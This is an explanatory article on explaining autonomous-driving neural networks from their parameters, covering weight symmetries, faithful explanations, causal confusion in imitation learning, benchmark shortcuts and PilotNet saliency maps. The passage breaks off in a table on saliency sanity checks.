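# Explaining autonomous driving decisions from neural network parameters: methods and limits

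## How a neural network comes to brake, and what explaining it would mean

An autonomous car converts readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, acceleration and braking without a human driver. Neural networks now do much of this conversion. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations performed by elements called units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors, called parameters or weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Training sets the weights, usually by adjusting millions or billions of them repeatedly until the output is close to what human drivers did in recorded traffic. When such a car slows near a pedestrian, no line of code contains the reason, because the code describes the arithmetic and nearly everything specific to driving is in the weights. Anyone who wants the reason has to work it out from the weights or find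 it by experiment.

### Named objects and learned numbers

Engineers traditionally split the driving task into stages, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual sequence. A perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where they will move over the next several seconds. A planning module, or planner, then produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions and speeds for the car. A control layer converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

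These stages pass labelled outputs to one another. If a modular car brakes, an engineer can open the log and find, for example, a pedestrian detected 18 metres ahead, a forecast that the pedestrian will enter the lane, and a planned trajectory that stops short of the crossing. If the "pedestrian" was a postbox, the engineer can find that mistake in the log too. The log does not explain why the detector mistook a postbox for a person, since the detector is usually a neural network itself, but it narrows the search to one module.

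Dividing the system into modules with named outputs can lose information the planner needs. Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) point out in *PARA-Drive* that modules apply thresholds and filters before they pass anything on. A half-recognised figure at the kerb may fall below the threshold, so the planner receives no information about it. Training the modules separately adds another problem, because a detector tuned to find as many objects as possible does not prioritise the ones that matter for the next manoeuvre.

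End-to-end driving responds to this by training one network, or a set of connected networks, as a whole for the final driving output. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn that the term has become overloaded. In the narrow sense it covers systems that go straight from camera to steering, such as ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau built in 1989, and Nvidia's 2016 network, now known as PilotNet. Many newer systems called end-to-end still compute maps, objects or forecasts along the way. Guan and colleagues count these as end-to-end because training couples the intermediate results to the plan. Training the whole system together makes it harder to explain, as was already clear with Nvidia's network. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, had meant some layers to extract features of the road and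 others to control the steering, but after joint training they could not say where one job ended and the other began.

Companies have settled at different points on this scale. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, while Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, rejects a purely end-to-end design. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo describes how the industry began with separate modules for pedestrians, car tracking and green lights, and why it merged such modules into fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which the parts of the model exchange both embeddings, which are long lists of numbers without names, and explicit objects and road elements. A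 separate layer then checks each proposed trajectory. This check can establish that a trajectory keeps within physical limits and traffic law without anyone knowing why the planner proposed it. Axios adds that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest record, which is a reason to treat Waymo's verdict on rivals with some care.

In the PARA-Drive design, object detection, mapping and planning run side by side, all reading from the same grid of learned numbers. The planner does not take the detected boxes as input, and engineers can switch off the other parts while the car is driving to save time. Weng and colleagues write that this does not reduce interpretability, which seems too generous. A box around a pedestrian on a screen shows that the grid held enough information to locate the pedestrian, but not that the planner used that information.

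### One decision, from image to trajectory

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a planner simple enough to trace from input to output. It uses a single front camera, yet its trajectories differed from those of human drivers by an average of 1.40 metres on recorded scenes, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three established designs.

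Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing ahead. The software resizes and crops the camera image to 512 by 512 pixels. A vision network, pretrained by others, divides the image into a 32 by 32 grid of patches. A small set of added layers adapts the network's output for driving and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The pedestrian is now represented by a pattern across a few of the 1,024 patch descriptions.

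Meanwhile the planner receives the car's own position, velocity and acceleration at 16 moments over the past four seconds, together with the intended route (straight, left or right). One layer of weights turns these 99 numbers into a list of 384 numbers called the query, which then passes through four transformer blocks. In each block, an operation called attention computes how well the query matches each patch, then adds to the query a mixture of the patches in which the best matches count most. The pedestrian can affect the car's speed only through attention.

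From the final query, further layers compute 50 proposals. Each consists of 20 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a rate of turning for every quarter of a second over the next five seconds. A fixed formula limits the acceleration to 8 metres per second squared in either direction, and plain mechanics does the rest:

new speed = max(0, old speed + acceleration × 0.25 s)

A car travelling at 10 m/s under a steady acceleration of −4 m/s² loses 1 m/s at every step. By the planner's equations, it stops after 2.5 seconds and 13.75 metres. A last set of layers gives each of the 50 proposals a score, and the planner outputs the proposal with the lowest score. In training, Gagvani and colleagues fitted this score to the average distance between the proposal and the path the human driver took. A low score therefore means that the path resembles human driving, and the formula includes no measure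 of safety.

The car brakes because a slowing proposal had the lowest of 50 scores. This explanation is correct but almost useless. No quantity in the chain is labelled "pedestrian". All the information from the image passed through the 384 numbers of the query, where it mixed with the speed history and the route. To establish that the car braked for the pedestrian, someone has to show that those numbers encoded the pedestrian's presence and that this information changed the proposals or their scores.

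### Parameters, activations and a network of one unit

The chain contains two kinds of numbers that are easy to confuse. Parameters are fixed once training ends, so they are the same in every scene. Activations are the values that units take as the network processes a particular scene, and they change with every image. The match strengths in attention are called "attention weights", but they are activations because the network computes them afresh each time. Bojarski and colleagues showed this difference in PilotNet. With the same parameters, the early layers' activations traced the outline of the road when the input was an unpaved track, and showed mostly noise when it was a forest with no road.

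Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares parameters to a compiled computer program and activations to the contents of its memory. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a parameter only describes how one activation affects another, so nobody can interpret it without knowing what the two activations represent.

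A network with a single unit shows what reading parameters is like when that condition holds. Let p be 1 if a pedestrian is ahead and 0 if not, let v be the car's speed in metres per second, and let the unit compute

brake = max(0, 2p + v/10 − 2)

The parameters are the weight of 2 on the pedestrian input, the weight of 1/10 on speed, and the bias, the constant −2. The max(0, …) turns negative sums into zero. Units that do this, called ReLUs, are very common.

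| Scene | 2p + v/10 − 2 | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 15 m/s | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pedestrian, 5 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty road, 15 m/s | −0.5 | 0 |
| Empty road, 25 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three parameters give the whole rule. A pedestrian contributes 2, which exactly cancels the bias, so with a pedestrian ahead the car brakes in proportion to its speed. Above 20 m/s (72 km/h), speed alone outweighs the bias, and the car brakes even on an empty road. The parameters don't show whether this is a flaw or what the designers wanted, since a deliberate speed limiter would look much the same.

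The second and fourth rows both give a brake value of 0.5, one because of a pedestrian and one because of speed. Nobody could tell them apart from the output alone.

### Why single weights lose their meaning

The example is readable because p and v have names and the output goes straight to the brake. Inside a larger network, a unit's output feeds other units through an outgoing weight. This alone means that the individual numbers can no longer be read in the same way.

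Give the braking unit an outgoing weight of 1. Now multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1:

brake = 0.1 × max(0, 20p + v − 20)

With a pedestrian at 15 m/s, the unit's activation is now 15 instead of 1.5, but the brake still receives 1.5. The same holds for every other scene. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor α, and its outgoing weight by 1/α, leaves its contribution unchanged, provided that scaling the unit's input by α also scales its output by α. ReLU units meet that condition because max(0, αz) equals α × max(0, z). *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that units with the S-shaped sigmoid or tanh functions do not meet it.

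The order of units in a layer is just as arbitrary. Swapping two units, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the sum that reaches the next layer unchanged. This works for any type of unit, as long as all units in the layer are of that type. A layer of ten ReLU units thus has ten free scaling factors and 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and a label such as "unit 7" only identifies where a unit is stored. Attention allows still more freedom. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show that one can multiply the weight matrix that produces the queries by any invertible matrix without changing the result, as long as one compensates in the matrix that produces the keys (the numbers against which attention compares the queries). Such a change mixes the entries within each matrix, so a single entry has no stable meaning, even up to scale.

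A given car has one particular set of weights, so its pedestrian weight is 2 and not 20, but that doesn't justify calling the weight large or ranking it above a weight of 1.5 elsewhere in the network. Rescaling does preserve the relations between weights. The pedestrian weight is 20 times the speed weight in both versions, so a pedestrian counts for as much as 20 m/s of extra speed. The threshold of 20 m/s on an empty road also stays the same. An explanation drawn from parameters has to rest on quantities like these, which depend on combinations of weights. In real networks it must also deal with superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so that single units respond to several unrelated things.

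### Three meanings of "why did it brake?"

Someone who asks why the car braked may want to know what that one decision depended on. When the one-unit car is travelling at 15 m/s with a pedestrian ahead, its braking is 1.5. Removing the pedestrian reduces braking to 0, while lowering the speed to 5 m/s with the pedestrian still there reduces it only to 0.5. The decision therefore depended on both inputs. A crash investigator usually wants this kind of explanation, of a single decision at a particular place and time.

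An engineer who has to repair the model or predict its future behavior needs to know the general rule it follows. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call explanations of single outputs local and explanations of a whole model global. They found few global explanations in end-to-end driving. The only example they could name was DeepTest, which generates tests but does not state the rule a model follows.

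A tiny network's rule can be worked out from its behaviour. An outsider could calculate all three parameters from the three rows of the table in which the car brakes, but only if they already knew that the car had one unit of this form and had tested the car at 25 m/s.

A regulator may go further and ask whether the rule holds for every input. Suppose the one-unit car is tested in a thousand runs, all at city speeds below 20 m/s, and brakes for every pedestrian and never without one. These runs would miss the fact that it also brakes on an empty road above 20 m/s. We can find this exception with algebra, and we can also prove that the car always brakes for a pedestrian, because the brake value is then v/10, which is above zero whenever the car moves. For networks with many layers, such guarantees require special methods and a great deal of computation.

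A correct answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. An accurate heat map of a single image does not provide a rule that the network follows across images. A proof that braking exceeds some minimum in a given range of scenes need not include how the network computed the braking.

### Faithful explanations and how interventions test them

Suppose the one-unit car is travelling at 25 m/s on an empty road when it slows and displays "slowing for a pedestrian". A passenger who has just glimpsed a figure on a footbridge would accept that explanation, but it is false, because p was 0 and the car's speed caused the braking. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the output. The paper is about language software, but its terms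 are now used well beyond that field.

Their most useful point is that human judgement cannot test faithfulness. A person able to tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human labels also fails, because the labels record what should have made the car brake rather than what did.

Jacovi and Goldberg also collect the assumptions behind existing tests. One is that if two models always give the same output, they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. This is debatable in general, because two quite different calculations can agree on every input, but it is hard to reject for the rescaled braking unit. A method that measured a weight's importance by its size would give 2 for one version and 20 for the other, although the two cars behave identically.

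They do not expect any explanation to pass every test. An explanation shorter than the network leaves something out, so it will fail on some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and stating the inputs for which an explanation is good enough. For example, "A moving car brakes if and only if a pedestrian is ahead" describes the one-unit network exactly at speeds up to 20 m/s but is wrong above that.

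*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers cannot watch a model's decision process directly and have to rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. An engineer with access to a driving network can record every activation, but the record doesn't show which numbers amount to a reason. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that any proxy must be able to refute the explanation it checks. This requires predictions about what the model will do under an intervention, meaning a change to one thing while everything else stays fixed.

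If a car braked because of a pedestrian, it should brake less when the pedestrian is removed and the crossing and traffic stay the same. Recorded driving alone rarely tests this, because pedestrians tend to appear together with crossings, low speeds and other cars that are already braking. An explanation that names any of these will fit the recordings about equally well.

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, carried out this experiment on video. They trained a model to predict from about one second of footage whether a driver would go or stop. Whenever it predicted "stop", they masked one vehicle or pedestrian at a time, in both the picture and the model's list of tracked objects, and ran the model again. They took the cause to be the object whose removal most raised the score for "go". In their main example, removing a crossing pedestrian changed the prediction from "stop"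 to "go".

On their test set, the method picked the same object as human annotators in 92.9 percent of congestion scenes, but in only 35.7 percent of the 84 scenes with a crossing pedestrian. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, the explanations could still be faithful despite the lower figure. The annotators marked what made a human stop, but the model may have predicted "stop" for some other reason, and a faithful method should then pick a different object.

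Removal can also mislead when two causes are each sufficient. Li and colleagues give the case of a car that waits behind another at a red light. Without the car in front, the driver would still wait because of the light, but it would be odd to conclude that the car in front was irrelevant. The one-unit network behaves similarly with a pedestrian at 25 m/s. It brakes at 2.5, and still brakes at 0.5 when the pedestrian is removed. A test that recorded only whether the car braked would find no effect. Measuring how hard it brakes, and changing causes together as well as singly, reveals the effect.

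An experimenter can also intervene inside the network by overwriting one activation, running the remaining layers and checking whether the trajectory changes. In the one-unit car, that means setting p to 0 while the pedestrian stays in front of the camera. In a planner with a 384-number query, the experimenter must first find out which combination of numbers to change.

Changes to the scene are simpler to make, and Gagvani and colleagues made them with an image-editing model. When they turned a green traffic light red in one scene, the selected trajectory changed from driving on to a full stop. They kept the car's past motion and route the same in both runs. Otherwise the result would have meant little, because past motion is also an input. A car that has been slowing for the last second will probably keep slowing, and a network can produce a convincing stop from that fact alone. They caution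 that an imperfect edit may alter more of the picture than intended.

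## Imitation-trained drivers that braked for the wrong reason

Imitation learning trains a network on recorded human driving. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the network sees only recorded inputs paired with the human's actions. Causal confusion occurs when the network bases its own actions on something that merely accompanies the human's. For example, a network may keep slowing because the car is already slowing, which is a real pattern in human driving but not the reason people brake. The term comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019).

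### The brake light on the dashboard

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two networks of identical design. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both networks predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

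This is a thought experiment, and arithmetic shows why A's rule scores so well. Suppose that in one minute of driving, recorded at ten frames a second, the driver brakes once, for three seconds, because a pedestrian steps out. Suppose also that the light in each frame shows what the driver did one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in two of the 600 frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, because those are the only frames in which the driver's action changes.

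On the road, A's own braking controls the light. The light is off as the car approaches a pedestrian, so A does not brake, and the light stays off. If A ever brakes by accident, the light comes on and A keeps braking. In the recordings, a human started and ended each period of braking, but no human does this on the road. Covering the dashboard forces the network to find the pedestrian, because nothing else in the image predicts the braking as well. The extra information made A worse because it offered an easier way to reach the same training score, and that method worked only while a human operated the brake.

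To test this, de Haan and colleagues used two simulated control tasks (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games. They trained some networks with the previous action in the input and others without it. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number drawn on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out recordings. Those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others' performance or never matched it. In Pong, the network given the extra number predicted the recordings better but played worse.

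Wang and colleagues compared two otherwise identical networks driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with a history of the car's positions and one without.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

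The collision counts varied widely (±5.72 and ±2.55), so that row is weak evidence on its own. The overall pattern is what causal confusion would produce, but scores alone cannot show that the network was copying its own past actions.

### Finding the causes by trial

The remedy in the paper considers every possible list of causes. An input with n separate factors has 2ⁿ such lists, because each factor either influences the expert's action or doesn't. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to cover all the lists by hiding a random selection of factors at each training step, with an extra input marking which ones were hidden. They then tested different lists in two ways. In one, they let the network act, recorded the total score of each run and estimated how much each factor contributed. In the other, they asked the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions varied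 most between lists.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the correct causes within tens of trial episodes. Trial runs also worked on the Atari games, but asking the expert did not. For these games, a second network first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong, replacing the numbers identified as irrelevant changed the printed digit and left the ball and paddles in place.

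Even on MountainCar, statistics on the recordings alone failed to identify the true causes of the expert's actions. Given the previous state and action, the two true causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the irrelevant factor carried 0.027 bits.

The remedy needs an input that divides into meaningful factors. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, performance fell. They also tested the remedy only in these simple settings. On a real street, a car trying out the wrong list of causes could hit someone.

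### Cars that stay stopped

The car's speed can mislead a network just as the brake light can. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks to drive in the simulator CARLA from a single camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. The networks need the speed because one still image does not show whether to accelerate or brake. But a car waiting at a red light has zero speed for many frames and stays still in all but the last. The networks learned to link low speed with not accelerating, so their cars stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

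Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem and counted a failure whenever a car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours. To reduce the problem, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to detect visual signs of motion. Some cars still got stuck, but the added task raised the success rate in an unfamiliar town and weather from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets. In dense traffic, the rate rose only from 13 to 24 percent.

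They also compared two networks trained identically except for the random seed. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger and ran out of time more often.

Some slowing that looks like caution is a compromise between driving on and stopping. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, trained a network on an expert program that aimed for only four speeds: 29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h. The network planned speeds in between when a green light might turn red or a cyclist might cut in. This happened to reduce collisions. The network hit other vehicles 0.70 times per kilometre, compared with 1.25 for a version that always used the single most likely speed.

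### Good scores without cameras

In an open-loop test, the planner's output has no effect on what happens next. Researchers compare its planned path with the path the human driver took, often on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network with no camera input. The network received only 21 numbers, which encoded the ego state (the car's own recent positions, velocity and acceleration) and a command to go left, right or straight.

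The small network built by Zhai and colleagues had an average error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a planner that used cameras and ego state, and 1.03 for UniAD, which used cameras without ego state in this comparison. With past positions alone, the small network's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35 and adding the command reduced it to 0.29. Its plans collided slightly more often than VAD's, in 0.19 percent of cases against 0.14, but that is a difference of two or three cases in 4,819. Zhai and colleagues called their own network an impractical toy and used its results to question the test.

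Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, went further and intervened on VAD's inputs.

| Change to the input | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m |

With blank images, VAD detected no objects, yet its plans hardly got worse. The large effect of speed is weak evidence of a flaw, since any sensible planner would plan a short path for a car whose reported speed is zero. The small effect of the images is stronger evidence, though part of the explanation is that 73.9 percent of nuScenes is straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually right. Blanking the images did raise the collision rate from 0.33 to 0.54 percent, so the cameras contributed something.

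Li and colleagues also proposed measuring the share of plans that cross the edge of the road. Their own camera-free network did worse (2.93 percent) than VAD (2.47) and UniAD (1.59). But VAD with its speed set to zero had the lowest share, 1.23 percent, because a car that hardly moves rarely reaches the kerb.

### What benchmarks and planners have changed

*NAVSIM* (2024) removes scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, which lowered that strategy's score from 79 to 22 percent. On the remaining scenes, a network given only ego state and a navigation goal scored 65.6, planners with sensors scored 83 to 84, and human drivers scored 94.8. Removing speed and acceleration from the inputs of TransFuser, a sensor-based planner, lowered its score by 1.5 to 2.6 points, so it was not simply extrapolating its own motion.

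Closed-loop tests, in which the planner's output affects what happens next, are harsher. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) reports that on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, the camera-free network of Zhai and colleagues had a driving score of 18.05 out of 100, no successful routes and a score of zero for braking. Closed-loop tests can also reward the wrong behavior. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models, so a car with the inertia problem would score well for comfort.

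Planners still use ego state, which is useful information. *S2Planner* (2026) calls its model a camera-and-ego-state planner because it takes in velocity, acceleration and past positions. Some newer models do seem to rely more on camera images. *PixelPilot* (2026) reports an error of 0.71 metres with images only and 0.90 metres with ego state only, whereas two earlier models built on language models did better without images. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge in end-to-end driving.

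### Why agreement with recordings cannot identify the reason

The argument behind these cases has four premises:

1. Behavior cloning and open-loop tests judge a network only by its outputs in recorded scenes.
2. In those scenes, the thing that makes people brake occurs together with other things, such as a lit brake light or a falling speed.
3. A network that responds to the real reason and one that responds to its companion can therefore give the same output in every recorded scene.
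4. The two would behave differently in a scene where one occurs without the other, so they brake for different reasons.

It follows that agreement with the recordings supports both networks equally and cannot show which of them is in the car.

A network with two weights makes this exact. Let p again mark a pedestrian ahead, let b be 1 if the brake light is on, and let

brake = w₁p + w₂b

Suppose the recordings contain only scenes with both a pedestrian ahead (p = 1) and the brake light on (b = 1), where the driver brakes, and scenes with neither, where the driver doesn't. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 then fits them perfectly. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Since p and b are always equal, both weights change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. Starting weights of 0.3 for p and 0.1 for b end up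 as 0.6 and 0.4, while 0.1 and 0.3 end up as 0.4 and 0.6. With a pedestrian ahead and the light off, the first car brakes at 0.6 and the second at 0.4. This difference comes entirely from the random starting weights.

Anyone can read the answer off these two weights. In a real planner, the practical way to get it is to switch off b and keep p.

Real recordings contain many such pairs. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) includes a case where two cars stop for the same red light and neither causes the other to stop, and one trained planner linked a car ahead with traffic-light compliance.

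### Would more varied recordings solve it?

Premise 2 usually has exceptions. Even in the one-minute example, the driver's action and the light did not match in two frames. If the two-weight network's data included one more scene, with a pedestrian, no light and full braking, only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 would fit the data.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general objection in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. Cloning recovers the expert's behavior if the network observes everything relevant, has unlimited data covering every situation and is flexible enough to represent the expert. They attributed the failures to covariate shift, in which the network's own actions lead it into situations that are rare in the recordings, and saw no role for causality. Plain cloning did very well on the standard benchmarks they tried.

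Spencer and colleagues are right that, under ideal conditions, imitation need not teach a network to brake for the wrong reason. Those conditions are hard to meet on a road, because careful drivers almost never record the decisive scene, in which a pedestrian is close ahead and the car should already be braking but isn't. Spencer and colleagues accept that mistakes can compound when the recordings leave out such situations and the network cannot match the expert exactly. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 over 100 decisions, the worst-case bound is 10 wrong decisions (100² × 0.001), compared with 0.1 if an expert labels the situations that the network itself gets into.

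More hours of driving do not necessarily add variety, as the stopped cars showed. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) could shrink a dataset without losing important information by checking whether each frame's correct output had changed from earlier frames. Removing a suspicious input may not eliminate a shortcut either. In the drone study *Aero-VPA* (2026), when the last command was withheld, the model used the measured velocity as a shortcut instead.

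A driver may brake for a reason missing from the recordings, such as a sound that no sensor picked up. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) shows that if such a hidden influence changes after training, reweighting the recorded scenes cannot correct the learned rule. In its worked example, two faulty networks scored 0.721 and 0.688 under training conditions, against 0.750 for the expert, so the fault was hard to notice.

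Training a planner on the consequences of its own mistakes works better than plain cloning. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a planner in simulation and rewarded it for staying near the recorded human's position and speed. On one test, the same network scored 53.64 after plain cloning and 90.38 after this training. It also benefited from ego state, a kind of input that hurt planners trained open loop. These results are good evidence that the planner drives better, but they don't identify the reason for any particular stop.

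Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, studied which objects influenced the plans of SparseDrive, a planner that was already trained. They removed one detected object at a time from the planner's internal list and measured how far the plan moved. Recordings alone can't distinguish a cause from a coincidence that holds in all of them, so they also used a geometric estimate of whether each object could affect the car. On average, relevant road users moved the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. In single frames, however, the most influential irrelevant road user could move it as much as a real cause did. Suppressing the irrelevant ones changed the standard open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem. The geometric estimate is also a judgement about what should matter. It would give a low value to a parked van beside the lane, although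 a good driver might slow down there in case a child steps out from behind it.

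## PilotNet and the heat maps of what a driving network looks at

Guo and colleagues could remove objects one at a time because SparseDrive keeps an internal list of them. A network that computes steering directly from pixels has no such list, so researchers drew heat maps, also called saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image thought to have influenced the output. Nvidia developed such a method for PilotNet, the steering network it built in New Jersey in 2015 and 2016, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020).

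### A network that only steers

PilotNet took one image from a front camera and output one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. It is zero when the car drives straight and negative in left turns. Five convolutional layers processed the image. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights (here 5 by 5 or 3 by 3) across its input and uses the same weights at every position, which is why PilotNet had about 27 million connections but only 250,000 parameters. Three further layers, which did not share weights, turned the result into 1/r.

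Bojarski and colleagues recorded about 72 hours of driving and trained only on frames in which the driver kept to a lane. Human drivers seldom drift off course, so the researchers added shifted and rotated images, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, PilotNet steered about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. The network is tiny by current standards. It never operated the brake, so its heat maps are evidence only about steering.

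### From activations to a picture

Deeper layers of a network tend to keep less irrelevant detail, but their resolution is lower. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, combined the deep layers with the sharper shallow ones. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, and the algorithm works on these grids:

1. Average the grids within each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
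2. Enlarge the grid from the deepest convolutional layer to the size of the grid below it.
3. Multiply the two grids, position by position.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next grid down, and continue until the result is as large as the input image.
5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and lay them over the image.

Suppose the deepest grid has two positions, with values 0 and 2, and the grid below it has four, with values 4, 1, 3 and 0. Enlarging the deepest grid to four positions gives 0, 0, 2, 2, and multiplying the two grids position by position gives 0, 0, 6, 0. The lower layer's strongest activation, 4, drops out of the map because the deeper layer's value is 0 there. Computing a map took 2 milliseconds, so the method could run live in a test car.

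In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) applied the method to PilotNet. The maps marked lane lines, the lower edges of other cars and, on roads without lines, parked cars or the grass verge. They also marked a half-hidden construction vehicle, a type that, as far as the researchers knew, was not in the training data. They did not mark a nearly horizontal crosswalk line, which makes sense because PilotNet only steers. A network that also had to brake would need to detect the crosswalk.

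The algorithm stops at the last convolutional layer and ignores the three layers that compute the steering. Reversing the sign of every weight and bias in PilotNet's output layer would therefore make the car steer left wherever it had steered right, without changing any of the heat maps.

The map is an approximation even within the convolutional layers. The VisualBackProp paper defines a pixel's contribution by following every path from that pixel to the last convolutional layer and multiplying along the way, but the algorithm computes something simpler:

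intended: pixel value × sum over paths of the product of w × a/(a + b)

computed: constant × pixel value × sum over paths of the product of a

Here w is the weight of a connection on the path, a is the activation of the unit it leads to, and b is that unit's bias. The computed version leaves out the weights, which affect the map only through the activations they produce. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small when the filters are small. Their evidence on road images was mainly that the maps looked sensible and resembled those of a slower method.

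### Shifting and masking the marked regions

In the 2017 paper, the researchers also tested how much the marked regions affected steering. They split each image into the marked region, widened by 30 pixels, and the background. They then shifted one part sideways while keeping the other in place, and measured the change in steering across 200 images. Shifting the marked region changed the median output nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

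This is good evidence that the marked regions together controlled the steering. But the researchers did not test the objects separately, so the lane lines could account for the whole effect and the construction vehicle for none of it. They also reported no comparison with a cruder map, such as one that marked every sharp edge on the road. That map would also contain the lane lines and might have passed the same test.

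Kim and Canny (2017) tested image regions one by one in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. An attention step in their steering network gave 200 image positions weights that added up to 1, then multiplied the activations at each position by its weight. The attention map is therefore part of the calculation rather than a picture drawn afterwards, but a position with a high weight still may not affect the output. Kim and Canny give the example of a network that attends to bushes because road signs often stand in such places, but then makes no use of the bushes.

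To find such cases, they scattered 500 random points over the map, placing more where attention was stronger, and grouped the points into clusters. They then blacked out one cluster at a time and kept only those whose removal affected the result. This eliminated 62 percent of the attended regions in one set of recordings and 58 percent in another. Adding attention did not make the steering less accurate, with an average error on the first set of 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 without.

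More than half of the regions in the raw maps thus explained the steering poorly. The filtered maps are better, but masking one region at a time can miss a cause that has a substitute, as in the red-light example. Lane lines may be such a case, because in one pair of VisualBackProp images the left line disappeared between frames and the bright area moved to the right line.

Kim and Canny also describe their criterion in two ways, as an effect on the output and as a loss of accuracy. The two give different results when a shadow pulls the steering away from what the human did. Removing it changes the output but improves the accuracy, so a filter based on accuracy would delete the shadow, which is what a crash investigator would be looking for. They excluded frames in which the car was moving at less than 1 m/s, so their results don't cover braking or standing still.

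Ordinary attention maps were less useful in ChauffeurNet, a later planner that works from a drawn overhead view of the road. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to this planner produced "vague and verbose" maps.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining the weights they replaced.

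| Method | How it draws the map | With scrambled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly | Changes (pass) |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's grids by their effect on the output and adds them up | Changes (pass) |
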